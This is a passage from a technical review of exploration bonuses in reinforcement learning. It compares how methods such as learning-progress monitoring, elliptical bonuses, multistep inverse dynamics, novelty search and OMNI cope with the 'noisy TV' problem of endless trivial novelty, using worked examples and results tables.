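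With these settings, the MiniGrid television barely changed how many states the agent visited, whereas an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visited far fewer. In Mario and Space Invaders, the agent with noise subtraction did better than all the others when the television was on. RND and the method from Pathak and colleagues did better when the television was off, but the subtraction was probably not the reason, because the same pixel-predicting method did about equally well without it. In Bank Heist, the subtraction made the car visit more of the maze but earn a lower score.

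The researchers acknowledge that the variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike those in the training data. Exploration leads the agent to such observations.

The surprise memory in *Beyond Surprise* works with the pattern of an error as well as its size. It adds three steps to RND:

1. It takes the full list of differences between the outputs of RND's two networks. The researchers call this list the surprise.
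2. It looks up the last 128 surprises in the current episode and combines the most relevant ones into an approximation of the new one.
3. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the surprise and its approximation and then tries to reconstruct them. The bonus is the reconstruction error.

If the agent has often seen similar surprises, the autoencoder reconstructs the new one well and the bonus is small, even if RND's own error is large. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder can also learn to pass white noise through more or less unchanged. The autoencoder only partly solved the problem. In an episode with views of the television, plain walls and the red box, the television still earned the highest bonus, although its lead was smaller than with RND alone. The autoencoder compresses about a thousand numbers into 32, so it could not reproduce arbitrary noise exactly.

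In other tasks without a television, the memory sometimes raised the average return even where RND alone had not lowered it. In a maze where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the average return was 0 without a bonus, 0.48 with RND and 0.79 with the memory added. In a maze with deadly lava, RND cut the return from 0.78 to 0.25, and adding the memory brought it back up to 0.71.

### Rewarding improvement

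Hou and colleagues reward learning progress, using a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It has two networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The second, the error model, estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest round of training. The bonus is

r = g(x, a) − log e,

where e is the mean squared error of the current prediction and g(x, a) is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the earlier error.

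If the typical error for opening a door falls from 0.20 to 0.10 after a round of training, the bonus is log 0.20 − log 0.10, or about 0.69. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same bonus, because the bonus depends only on the ratio of the two errors. On static, the typical error is the same before and after training, so the bonuses average zero, though individual ones may be slightly positive or negative.

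A simpler design would keep a copy of the old network and compare its error with the new one's on each observation. Hou and colleagues show that such a bonus can be negative even when the model has gained information. They prove that a bonus using the average error from the error model is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero when the gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent at each step. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that a larger gain earns a larger bonus.

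Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. A good bonus should soon be equal for both kinds of pair. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then its bonus was higher for the random pairs. EDT, the bonus for distance from earlier states in the episode, stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

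The second test was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states and no true reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step, making it an effectively infinite screen. In another, the agent saw a random CIFAR-10 photograph instead of the maze whenever it stood idle. LPM visited the most states in both versions, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs. Without noise, EDT visited the most states, with 1,276.

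LPM visited an average of 1,348 states across all three versions of the maze, which implies about 1,269 in the version without noise. It visited about 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it. A useless wall should not help an agent explore, so some of the differences in this test may be due to chance. LPM's average lead over the next-best method was 95 states, which is smaller than the difference between its own results with and without the noisy wall.

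The third test was a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. This screen is also effectively infinite. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the percentage that each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among networks | 91.2 | 61.0 |
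| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Pathak and colleagues' method | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth of the seven methods without noise. Its lead over disagreement among networks is uncertain, because its coverage with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs. Noise subtraction lost 60% of its coverage, much worse than in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own experiments. This suggests that its success depends on the environment or on how carefully the designer tunes it.

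Hou and colleagues also ran Atari games in which idling brought up a random CIFAR-10 photograph, with these photographs as noise. LPM came first in four of six comparisons. The noise reduced LPM's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but lost its entire score with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge without noise, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took 40 to 50 million.

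### Endless images in a fixed order

None of these experiments used a television with an endless series of unique images in a fixed order, so we have to infer from the designs of the four remedies how they would handle one. Suppose each button press brings up the next picture, and the pictures are unrelated and never repeat.

The distance bonus would probably fail on a television that only moves to the next channel. Channel 500 is 499 presses away from channel 1, so a network that estimated distances perfectly would treat it as distant, and the agent could keep earning bonuses by changing channels. In Savinov and colleagues' experiments, the special action could bring up any of the photographs, so they were all about one step apart. The bonus should work only if the agent can likewise jump to any channel in a few steps. Even then, the network would have to classify unfamiliar pictures as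 near. That may be harder when they fill the whole view than it was in the experiments, where three-quarters of the view still showed the maze.

Noise subtraction should still work when the screen shows unrelated pictures. A network that has never seen the next picture can't predict it, whether the order is fixed or random. The network can learn that pressing the button leads to large errors and raise its variance estimate to match, which reduces the bonus to about zero. But the variance estimate reflects how large the errors usually are, not whether more training would remove them, so the agent might also lose its bonus for parts of the maze that are hard to predict at first but learnable.

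The surprise memory is harder to judge. Its bonus would fade if RND's errors on new pictures followed patterns that the autoencoder could learn, but would remain if each picture produced a new kind of error. Photographs differ from one another more noticeably than patches of static do, so the result with white noise may not carry over to them. Even with white noise, looking at the television still earned the agent more reward than looking at anything else.

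LPM should also work when the pictures are unrelated, because it measures the error on each picture before training on it. Once the network has learned what an average picture looks like, the bonus should stay close to zero.

LPM does reward the agent for useless lessons, such as learning each of the endless card games. If the error model predicts large errors in an unfamiliar game, the agent starts each game without a penalty and earns a bonus for learning it, so it could keep playing forever. If the error model predicts small errors, the penalty at the start of each game roughly cancels the bonus for learning it, and the games may stop attracting the agent.

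## Games in which no observation repeats

A novelty bonus can also fail when there is no television. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, give the example of a household robot whose camera records a clock and the trees moving outside the window. Neither matters for the robot's work, but together they can make every image unique. If the bonus depends on how often the robot has seen an image, every image then earns the full bonus, wherever the robot goes.

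### The same bonus everywhere

An infinite television holds an agent because it gives more reward than the places around it. In the earlier example, the agent earned 0.05 per step at the television and 0.01 per step in a familiar corridor. Suppose a clock visible from every square of the maze replaces the television. The agent now earns 0.05 per step everywhere, including in the familiar corridor. Any route earns a total of 5, the same as watching the television did, so the agent has no reason to stay in one place or to look for new squares. It explores only as far as its random actions take it.

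A constant bonus does more harm if reaching the goal ends the episode. A goal with a true reward of 1 is then worth less than wandering forever, so an agent that finds the goal learns to avoid it. The bonus also teaches the agent to avoid deadly traps, which can make its behaviour look more sensible than it is.

Pseudo-counts and RND generalise between similar images, so they may still work when a small clock is changing in the corner of the screen. They are less likely to work when the changing details fill much of the image.

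### The Random Disco Maze

*Never Give Up* (2020) introduced the Random Disco Maze, a test of this problem in which the walls change colour randomly at every step. In the version used by *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), the maze measures 21 by 21 squares and the agent sees all of it at once. The agent can move in four directions, and the episode ends when it steps into a wall, reaches the goal or has taken 500 steps. If 200 pieces of wall each had five possible colours, there would be about 10¹⁴⁰ possible images for each position of the agent.

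*Never Give Up* addresses this problem by measuring novelty only in things the agent can influence. Like Pathak and colleagues' method, it compresses each observation into features by training networks to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Researchers call this task inverse dynamics because it works backwards from an outcome to an action. The wall colours don't help with the prediction, so the features can leave them out.

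Pathak and colleagues used the features to measure prediction errors, but *Never Give Up* uses them to measure how far the current observation is from earlier ones in the same episode. The agent finds the k most similar entries in its memory and receives a bonus of

1/√(K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₖ), where Kᵢ = ε/(dᵢ²/m² + ε).

Here dᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, m² is a typical squared distance between neighbours, and ε is a small constant. The full formula has another small constant to prevent division by zero. Kᵢ is 1 for an identical entry and close to 0 for a distant one, so the sum is an approximate count. With k = 10 and ε = 0.001, an observation identical to ten entries earns 0.32, while one at the typical distance from all its neighbours earns about 10.

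If the features included the wall colours, two views from the same square could look as different as views from opposite corners, and standing still would earn about as much as moving. In the Random Disco Maze, the agent with learned features did learn to explore. An agent with the same bonus but features from an untrained random network did not, so the features must account for the difference. An agent with RND did not learn to explore either.

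*Never Give Up* also points to the same problem in Pitfall!, one of the Atari games on which RND brought no benefit. The game's on-screen timer provides spurious novelty.

The memory in *Never Give Up* starts empty in each episode, so this part of the bonus does not depend on where the agent went in earlier episodes. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* keeps a longer record by grouping similar observations into clusters and counting visits to each cluster. In its disco maze, most clusters at first lay near the corner where every episode began. They later spread evenly across the maze, even though the agent probably never saw the same image twice.

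### Elliptical bonuses

Henaff and colleagues use inverse-dynamics features with a different measure of novelty. Their method, E3B, keeps track of how much the agent has seen in each direction of the space of features. Let φ be the feature vector of the current observation, a list of d numbers. The bonus is

b = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all earlier observations in the episode, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ makes C invertible. The bonus is called "elliptical" because the region where it stays below a given value is an ellipsoid.

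Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has made 99 observations, all with the features (1, 0). C is then a diagonal matrix with the entries 100 and 1. Another observation at (1, 0) gives a reward of 1/100 = 0.01, while one at (0, 1) gives a reward of 1. An observation at (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.36/100 + 0.64, or about 0.64, mostly from the part in the new direction.

If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others, the bonus depends only on the state's visit count. Each term φᵢφᵢᵀ then adds 1 to the diagonal entry of C for the state visited, so that entry equals λ plus the number of visits N. The bonus is 1/(N + λ), or about 1/N. This shrinks faster than the 1/√N that the classical guarantees of near-optimal behaviour require, but the count restarts with each episode.

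With a fixed number of features, the total bonus grows slowly even if every observation is unique. By a standard identity for determinants, adding an observation with bonus bₜ multiplies the determinant of C by 1 + bₜ. Over T steps, therefore,

log(1 + b₁) + … + log(1 + b_T) = log(det C / λᵈ).

Suppose that no feature vector is longer than 1. The d eigenvalues of C then add up to at most λd + T. The determinant is their product, which is largest when they are all equal, so the right-hand side is at most d·log(1 + T/(λd)). With λ = 1, no single bonus exceeds 1, and any such b is at most 1.44·log(1 + b). The total bonus is therefore at most

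1.44·d·log(1 + T/d).

The table compares this limit with a bonus of 1 for every new observation. The limit is for d = 256, the smallest size that Henaff and colleagues typically used.

| Steps | Total if every observation counts as new | Upper limit for the elliptical bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 587 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,363 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,055 |

This is because 256 features have only 256 independent directions. Once the agent has seen plenty of each, any new observation is a new combination of familiar directions.

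This also limits how long the agent watches an infinite television, which it would never leave with a plain count. If the static on the screen is spread evenly over the 256 directions and the bonus is weighted by β = 0.05, the agent earns 0.05/(1 + t/256) per step after t steps of watching. In the earlier example, the agent left for the goal when the bonus fell below 0.0082, which would now happen after about 1,300 steps.

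However, E3B rebuilds C from scratch in each episode. If an episode lasted 1,000 steps, the agent would still be watching the television when it ended, and would receive the full bonus for watching again in the next one. Henaff and colleagues tested a version that kept C throughout training, which would prevent this, but it did significantly worse on their tasks. The limit also means that a useful new state earns little bonus if its features are a mixture of familiar ones.

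The bonus for the same place also changes at every step, and the agent cannot see C, so it does not know which directions still earn a large bonus. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) add this information to the agent's input and report that it improves E3B. The enlarged input almost never repeats, but this does no harm because the method still computes novelty from the original features.

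### Sixteen tasks with a step counter

Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small levels based on the dungeon game NetHack. Most levels change from one episode to the next. The agent sees a map made of symbols, a text message and a list of statistics, including a count of the steps taken so far.

The counter alone makes an ordinary count of observations uninformative. NovelD, which rewards moves to more novel states, gives this reward only for observations that are new in the current episode. With the counter, almost every observation is new, and NovelD failed on all but two tasks.

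The researchers then tried counting only part of the observation. When NovelD counted the agent's positions, it did very well on the nine tasks that mainly require finding a way through a level. It failed on all seven tasks that require a skill, such as picking up a wand and zapping it, because using an object doesn't change the agent's position. Counting messages had the opposite effect, because each stage of using the wand produces a new message but walking through an open room produces none.

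Counting the symbolic map worked in a level of six rooms whose doors were already open, but failed in the same level with closed doors. Opening a door changes a symbol on the map, so every square the agent has already visited counts as new again. With five doors, each square could count as new up to 32 times. Unlike the step counter, the doors matter for the task, but the extra novelty still leads the agent to revisit old squares.

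E3B received the whole observation, including the counter. On average over the 16 tasks, it clearly outperformed all the other methods, including the NovelD versions with hand-picked features. It did significantly worse when the researchers replaced the inverse-dynamics features with those of a random network or of the agent's own policy. In photorealistic models of homes, where the agents trained on the bonus alone, E3B also explored unfamiliar buildings more fully than RND, NovelD or Pathak and colleagues' method.

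*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* gives exact scores for simpler count-based bonuses in MiniHack. It compares a count over all of training, a count within the episode, and the product of the two bonuses. A score near 1 means that the agent usually reaches the goal, and agents without a bonus scored close to 0. These are averages over five runs:

| Level | What the agent counts | All of training | Within the episode | Product |
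|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava, new map each episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava, new map each episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Key and locked room, new layout each episode | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors, same map each episode | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The two rows for the rooms with lava show that the score depends heavily on what the agent counts. If it counts positions over all of training, it uses up the bonus for a square on one map and then neglects that square on a later map, where the goal may be. A message such as "The door opens!" means progress on every map, so a count of messages stays useful. The agent has time to explore only some of the corridors in each episode. A count within the episode gives the same bonus for any corridor not yet visited in that episode, so the agent can keep choosing the same dead end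 in later episodes. Scores in these corridors varied greatly from run to run.

The same study found that multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's improved results on the 16 tasks, but adding them did not. This is probably because RND's bonus shrinks during training while E3B's resets each episode, so E3B's bonus eventually makes up most of the sum. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the map never changes, E3B alone did poorly, but multiplying the bonuses worked nearly as well as RND alone.

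The nearest-neighbour bonus from *Never Give Up* did much worse than E3B in this study, even though it also used inverse-dynamics features. The study suggests that a single feature with large values can dominate an ordinary distance. E3B reduces this risk by rescaling the features with C⁻¹.

### Guarantees against uncontrolled changes

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, asked when an agent can be sure of exploring efficiently despite irrelevant changes. Their example is an agent walking beside a pond. Its camera shows the path, but also ducks, ripples and changing light. They split the state into an endogenous part s, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous part ξ, which it cannot. The two parts develop separately:

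P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ).

The agent's next position depends on its current position and its action, while the ducks' next positions depend only on their current positions. The ducks may move in regular patterns, and the number of exogenous states can be arbitrarily large.

Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), looks for one fixed sequence of actions, or path, to each endogenous state. For each time step, it does the following:

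1. It extends every path it has kept so far by each possible action.
2. It follows these longer paths at random, many times, and records the last observation each time.
3. It trains a classifier to tell from that observation which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability for every observation, it drops one of them.

For example, "north, then east" and "east, then north" may lead to the same square. The best classifier then gives them equal probabilities, so PPE keeps only one of the two paths. The ducks' movements don't help the classifier, because they are the same on average whichever path the agent takes.

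Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE keeps no more than S paths for each time step, and that these reach every endogenous state almost as reliably as any policy could. Here S is the number of endogenous states. The number of episodes required is at most proportional to

S²A²H·log(|F|SAH/δ),

where A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode and |F| is the number of classifiers among which the training chooses. Neither the number of possible images nor the number of exogenous states appears in the formula, although more complicated images may call for a larger |F|.

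The guarantee assumes that each observation contains enough information to identify the state, that the set of classifiers includes the best possible one, and that the endogenous part is nearly deterministic. Its transition probabilities can differ from those of a deterministic model by no more than 1/(4SH) in total, where S is the number of endogenous states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states and 50 steps, the limit is 0.00005, so an agent that slipped once in every thousand moves would exceed it.

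PPE works with whole paths because predicting a single action can discard too much information. For example, suppose an agent in a circular corridor of 300 squares can step left, step right or stand still. Its position modulo 3 (the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3) in two successive observations is enough to identify the action between them. Features that kept only this remainder would predict every action perfectly, but they would treat squares 1, 4, 7 and so on as the same place, so a count based on them would distinguish only three groups of squares. *Never Give Up* also acknowledges limits to what an agent can learn from two successive observations.

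Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten actions per step, where one wrong choice rules out the main reward. A random sequence opens a five-step lock about once in 100,000 attempts. They also mixed random bits, which the agent could not affect, into the observations. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent with RND solved only the two shortest within 500,000 episodes, and a method based on predicting single actions solved none.

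In a 7 by 7 grid with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE stopped confusing different endogenous states after 200,000 episodes per time step. This is a lot of experience for a grid with at most 196 endogenous states, so the result supports the theory more than it shows that PPE is practical.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) applies the same idea to learning features, by predicting the agent's first action from two observations several steps apart. In the circular corridor, moving five squares right in five steps shows that every action was "right". The position's remainder modulo 3 can't distinguish this from a move of two squares, so the features have to record positions more precisely. The guarantee requires fully deterministic endogenous dynamics and a limit on the number of steps between any two endogenous states.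 Without that limit, some places could always be too far apart for the training to distinguish them.

According to *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024), predicting actions over several steps can still be insufficient, so the paper adds a model that predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. There can also be several valid ways to divide a state into endogenous and exogenous parts. For example, a clock that runs independently of the agent could go in either part. The paper's method is therefore designed to find the division with the fewest endogenous states, which leaves the clock out of the endogenous part.

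### Giving the agent the remote control

These guarantees cover a television that changes channel by itself, because its picture belongs to the exogenous part of the state. If the agent has a remote control, the picture depends on its actions and becomes endogenous. Even the smallest valid set of endogenous states then has to include the channel. This is true even when the programme is useless, because the theory classifies parts of the state only by whether the agent can affect them.

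If a maze has 200 squares and a television with 1,000 channels that the agent can step through in a fixed order, there are 200,000 endogenous states instead of 200, and the factor S² in PPE's guarantee is a million times larger. With infinitely many channels, the guarantee gives no finite bound. If the button brings up a random channel, the dynamics are no longer nearly deterministic, so the guarantee doesn't apply even with a few channels. The agents in Savinov and colleagues' mazes could switch to a random channel, and Pathak and colleagues' features did not protect them from the television.

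A similar trap appeared by accident in Henaff and colleagues' experiments. The skill tasks in MiniHack normally allow 78 actions, many of which only produce a message. For example, trying to pay without a shopkeeper present produces a message that there is nobody to pay, and fighting with no enemy nearby produces "You attack thin air." NovelD with message counts learned to take one useless action after another because each message was new in that episode. E3B behaved similarly. The researchers suspect that its features kept the messages because a message about paying shows that the agent tried to pay.

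The supply of messages was limited but was available again in every episode, like a television with a few dozen channels under an episodic bonus. The elliptical bonus fades within an episode, but this did not stop the agent.

None of the methods solved the skill tasks with all 78 actions. Henaff and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of each task to remove the actions that were not useful for it, so the agent no longer had to discover which actions were useless. Their results on the seven skill tasks come from these restricted versions.

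## Open-ended search: mazes without walls and endless trivial tasks

Most of the agents described so far had a task, and novelty helped them find its reward. In open-ended search, novelty is the main aim. Researchers want programs that keep producing new behaviours or learning new tasks, without any final goal. Trivial novelty is then harder to escape, because no task reward draws the search away from it.

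### Selecting for novelty alone

An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of candidate solutions, lets the best reproduce with small random changes, and repeats. "Best" usually means closest to the goal, as measured by a fitness function. This fails when the way to the goal first leads away from it. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, and the way out is to push them together.

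Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the selection altogether. Their method, novelty search, dates from *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it can simply be the place where the robot stopped. The algorithm compares each new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these,

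ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]/k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest behaviours. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and any behaviour that scores above a threshold joins the archive.

In the maze experiments, a small neural network steered a robot for a fixed time, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Goal-directed search scored each network by how close to the goal the robot finished, while novelty search scored it by the squared distance between its finishing point and others. Both searches otherwise used the same algorithm, which started with very small networks and added nodes and connections over the generations. As a control, the researchers also ran the algorithm with random scores.

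The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. The researchers then removed two of this maze's walls, which let robots drive out into empty space. These are the numbers of runs that produced a successful robot:

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, enclosed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
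| Hard, enclosed | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in almost every run, after about 35,000 tests on average. Goal-directed search did no better than a search using random scores, because it kept heading into dead ends. (The paper reports 3 successes for goal-directed search in one place and 4 in another.) Removing two walls cut novelty search's success rate from 98% to 5%, which was not significantly better than the rate for goal-directed search.

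### Why the walls mattered

In the enclosed maze, a robot that drives into the nearest wall soon stops being novel, because many others have already finished there. To finish somewhere new, it has to steer around walls and through gaps, using skills that also lead to the goal. Outside the maze, a robot can finish somewhere new by driving off in a slightly different direction, which takes almost no skill and teaches the network nothing about the maze.

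As an invented example, suppose the maze is a square with sides of 100 units, and the search has recorded 10,000 finishing points spread evenly inside it, about 1 unit apart. If robots can also drive up to 1,000 units in any direction, the available area is about 314 times as large, and the same number of points spread over it would be about 18 units apart. With novelty measured by squared distance, a typical new point outside would score about 300 times as much as one in the well-covered maze. Filling the larger area as densely would take more than three million robots, while the runs in the enclosed maze stopped after 250,000.

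The empty space therefore acts as the infinite TV. The robot's limited time restricts how far it can go, but there are still far more places within reach than the search can test. Here the problem affects a population instead of a single agent. No individual robot gets stuck outside, but the robots that drive out have more descendants, and later generations inherit their steering.

Novelty search can still work when there are many possible behaviours. In another test in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour by 200 positions along the robot's route instead of one. This made the number of possible behaviours enormous, but the search needed about the same number of tests as before. They suggest that trying small networks first helps, because erratic routes generally need larger ones. This order doesn't help in the open maze, where even a very small network can drive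 the robot straight out.

A coarser description of behaviour might help. When the researchers divided the enclosed maze into a grid and treated all finishing points in the same square as identical, only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. In the open maze, the designer could treat all points outside the maze as one behaviour, just as "television on" covers every channel. To do this, the designer would have to know in advance that nothing useful lies outside.

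Physical limits can restrict a search for novelty in the same way as walls. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which can fall over in only so many ways before a new behaviour has to involve some walking. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for goal-directed search. Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to have more difficulty with problems that lack these limits, such as classifying patterns.

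### Requiring a minimum

One remedy is to let a candidate reproduce only if its behaviour meets a basic requirement, called a minimal criterion. Selection still favours novelty among the candidates that meet it. The idea comes from biology, where an organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many different ways. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) gives another example from Chromaria, a simulated world where a creature has offspring if it settles somewhere with colours similar to its own.

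In the open maze, the criterion could require the robot to finish inside the original boundary. Robots that finished outside it would then leave no descendants, however novel their finishing points, and the search would again have a limited area to fill.

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley added minimal criteria to novelty search. In two maze experiments, the combination found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search.

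The remedy takes a lot of computation when few behaviours qualify. If one random network in a thousand meets the criterion, an initial population of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none that do. The algorithm then has no basis for choosing parents and has to search at random until it finds a network that qualifies. Each candidate needs a full test, even if it is then rejected. The designer could start from a network that already qualifies, but would have to obtain it by some other method.

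A strict criterion can also bring back the problem that novelty search was meant to avoid. In the finger trap, a criterion that required the fingers to stay at least as far apart as they were at the start would rule out the one move that works. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that minimal criteria restrict the search. A loose criterion, however, may allow endless useless behaviours. If the maze contained an infinite television and the behaviour description included the picture on the screen, a robot could stay inside the boundary and still finish in front of a new picture every time.

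*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) drops the novelty score and keeps only the minimal criterion. Mazes evolve together with the robots that have to solve them, without a behaviour description or an archive. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes through them. Removing the novelty score prevents robots from exploiting it, but the minimal criterion doesn't measure whether a new maze differs from earlier ones in any way that matters.

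### Learning one more trivial task

Lehman and Stanley noticed a related problem even in the enclosed maze. Long after a robot has reached the goal, novelty search can keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Stopping at each point can be described as a task the robot has learned. The number of such tasks has no limit, but a person watching would soon lose interest.

The same thing can happen to agents that choose their own tasks. A common method is to train mostly on tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate has recently changed. This avoids tasks that are already easy or still impossible, but not trivial variants of tasks the agent has learned. Suppose an agent has learned to collect five pieces of wood in a game. Its success rate at collecting six may start lower and rise with practice, so the task shows learning progress. The agent can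 then practise collecting seven, and so on, in a series of tasks that resembles the endless card games on the infinite television.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The method filters tasks with a language model, on the theory that a model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people find interesting or boring.

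The algorithm first weights each task by the agent's learning progress on it. The researchers then prompt the language model with a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and a few examples of good choices. The model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring, and the algorithm multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001. The filter changes which tasks the agent practises, but the agent's reward still comes only from completing tasks.

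### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, as interesting. They added 90 boring variants that repeat a task, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They then tested OMNI in BabyAI, a small grid of rooms where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row and there are 1,364 possible tasks.

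The third, AI2-THOR, is a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. Since labelling every task is impossible, the language model GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the conditions a program used to check whether the agent had succeeded.

The researchers compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with choosing tasks at random. The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned when the success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

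| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is the clearest evidence that trivial variants had been holding the agent back. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, an agent without the filter would spend 86% of its training on the boring ones. With a filter that labelled every task correctly, it would spend less than 1%. OMNI's agent nevertheless learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46 for the agent without the filter. It seems to have learned the repeated versions better by practising the 15 different tasks than it would have by practising the repeats.

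The other two results are harder to interpret. In BabyAI, the average success rate over all tasks stayed below 1% with every method. In AI2-THOR, the two baselines used randomly generated tasks with up to ten stages. Most of these tasks were too difficult for the agent. In OMNI, GPT-4 was told which tasks the agent could already do and proposed ones it might be able to learn next. OMNI's advantage in AI2-THOR may come largely from these easier tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the judgement of interestingness helped.

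The discount of 0.001 also becomes less effective as the number of boring tasks grows, which did not matter with 90 variants. If Crafter had 15,000 boring tasks with as much learning progress as the interesting ones, their combined weight would equal that of the 15 interesting tasks, and the agent would spend half its time on them. With infinitely many, it would spend nearly all its time on them. In an unlimited set of tasks, the language model has to exclude trivial ones entirely, which is closer to what it does in AI2-THOR.

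### Inventing the environment as well

OMNI could only choose tasks within an existing environment. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment too. One model receives a sample of similar tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, then proposes a task in words. Another turns the proposal into a program that simulates the objects, calculates the reward and determines when the episode ends. A model then compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting. An agent trains on the remaining tasks.

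In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check discarded one. The system based some tasks on earlier ones. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system produced a bridge with both. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the system produced one with fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without an archive and one without a judgement of interestingness. The full system did significantly better than both on two measures, but neither measure shows whether the tasks were worthwhile. The first places each task on a map, with similar tasks close together, and counts how many squares of the map the tasks fill. This measures novelty, so a list of different but useless tasks could also score well.

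The second measure counts the tasks that were suitably difficult, that an agent learned, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system selects tasks using a very similar rating, so it has an advantage on this measure from the start. The count kept rising for as long as the researchers could afford to run the system. This doesn't show that the new tasks were more than trivial, since an agent with a count-based bonus would also keep finding new channels on an infinite television.

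*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents, using models that can visually inspect what the agents have learned to do. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) instead defines interestingness as a guide to which data or problems will later help a system describe its experience more compactly. OMNI's learning progress, by contrast, measures recent changes. Under the newer definition, a new card game with learnable rules would still count as interesting, unless the system expected the rules to resemble those it already knew.

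### One proxy for another

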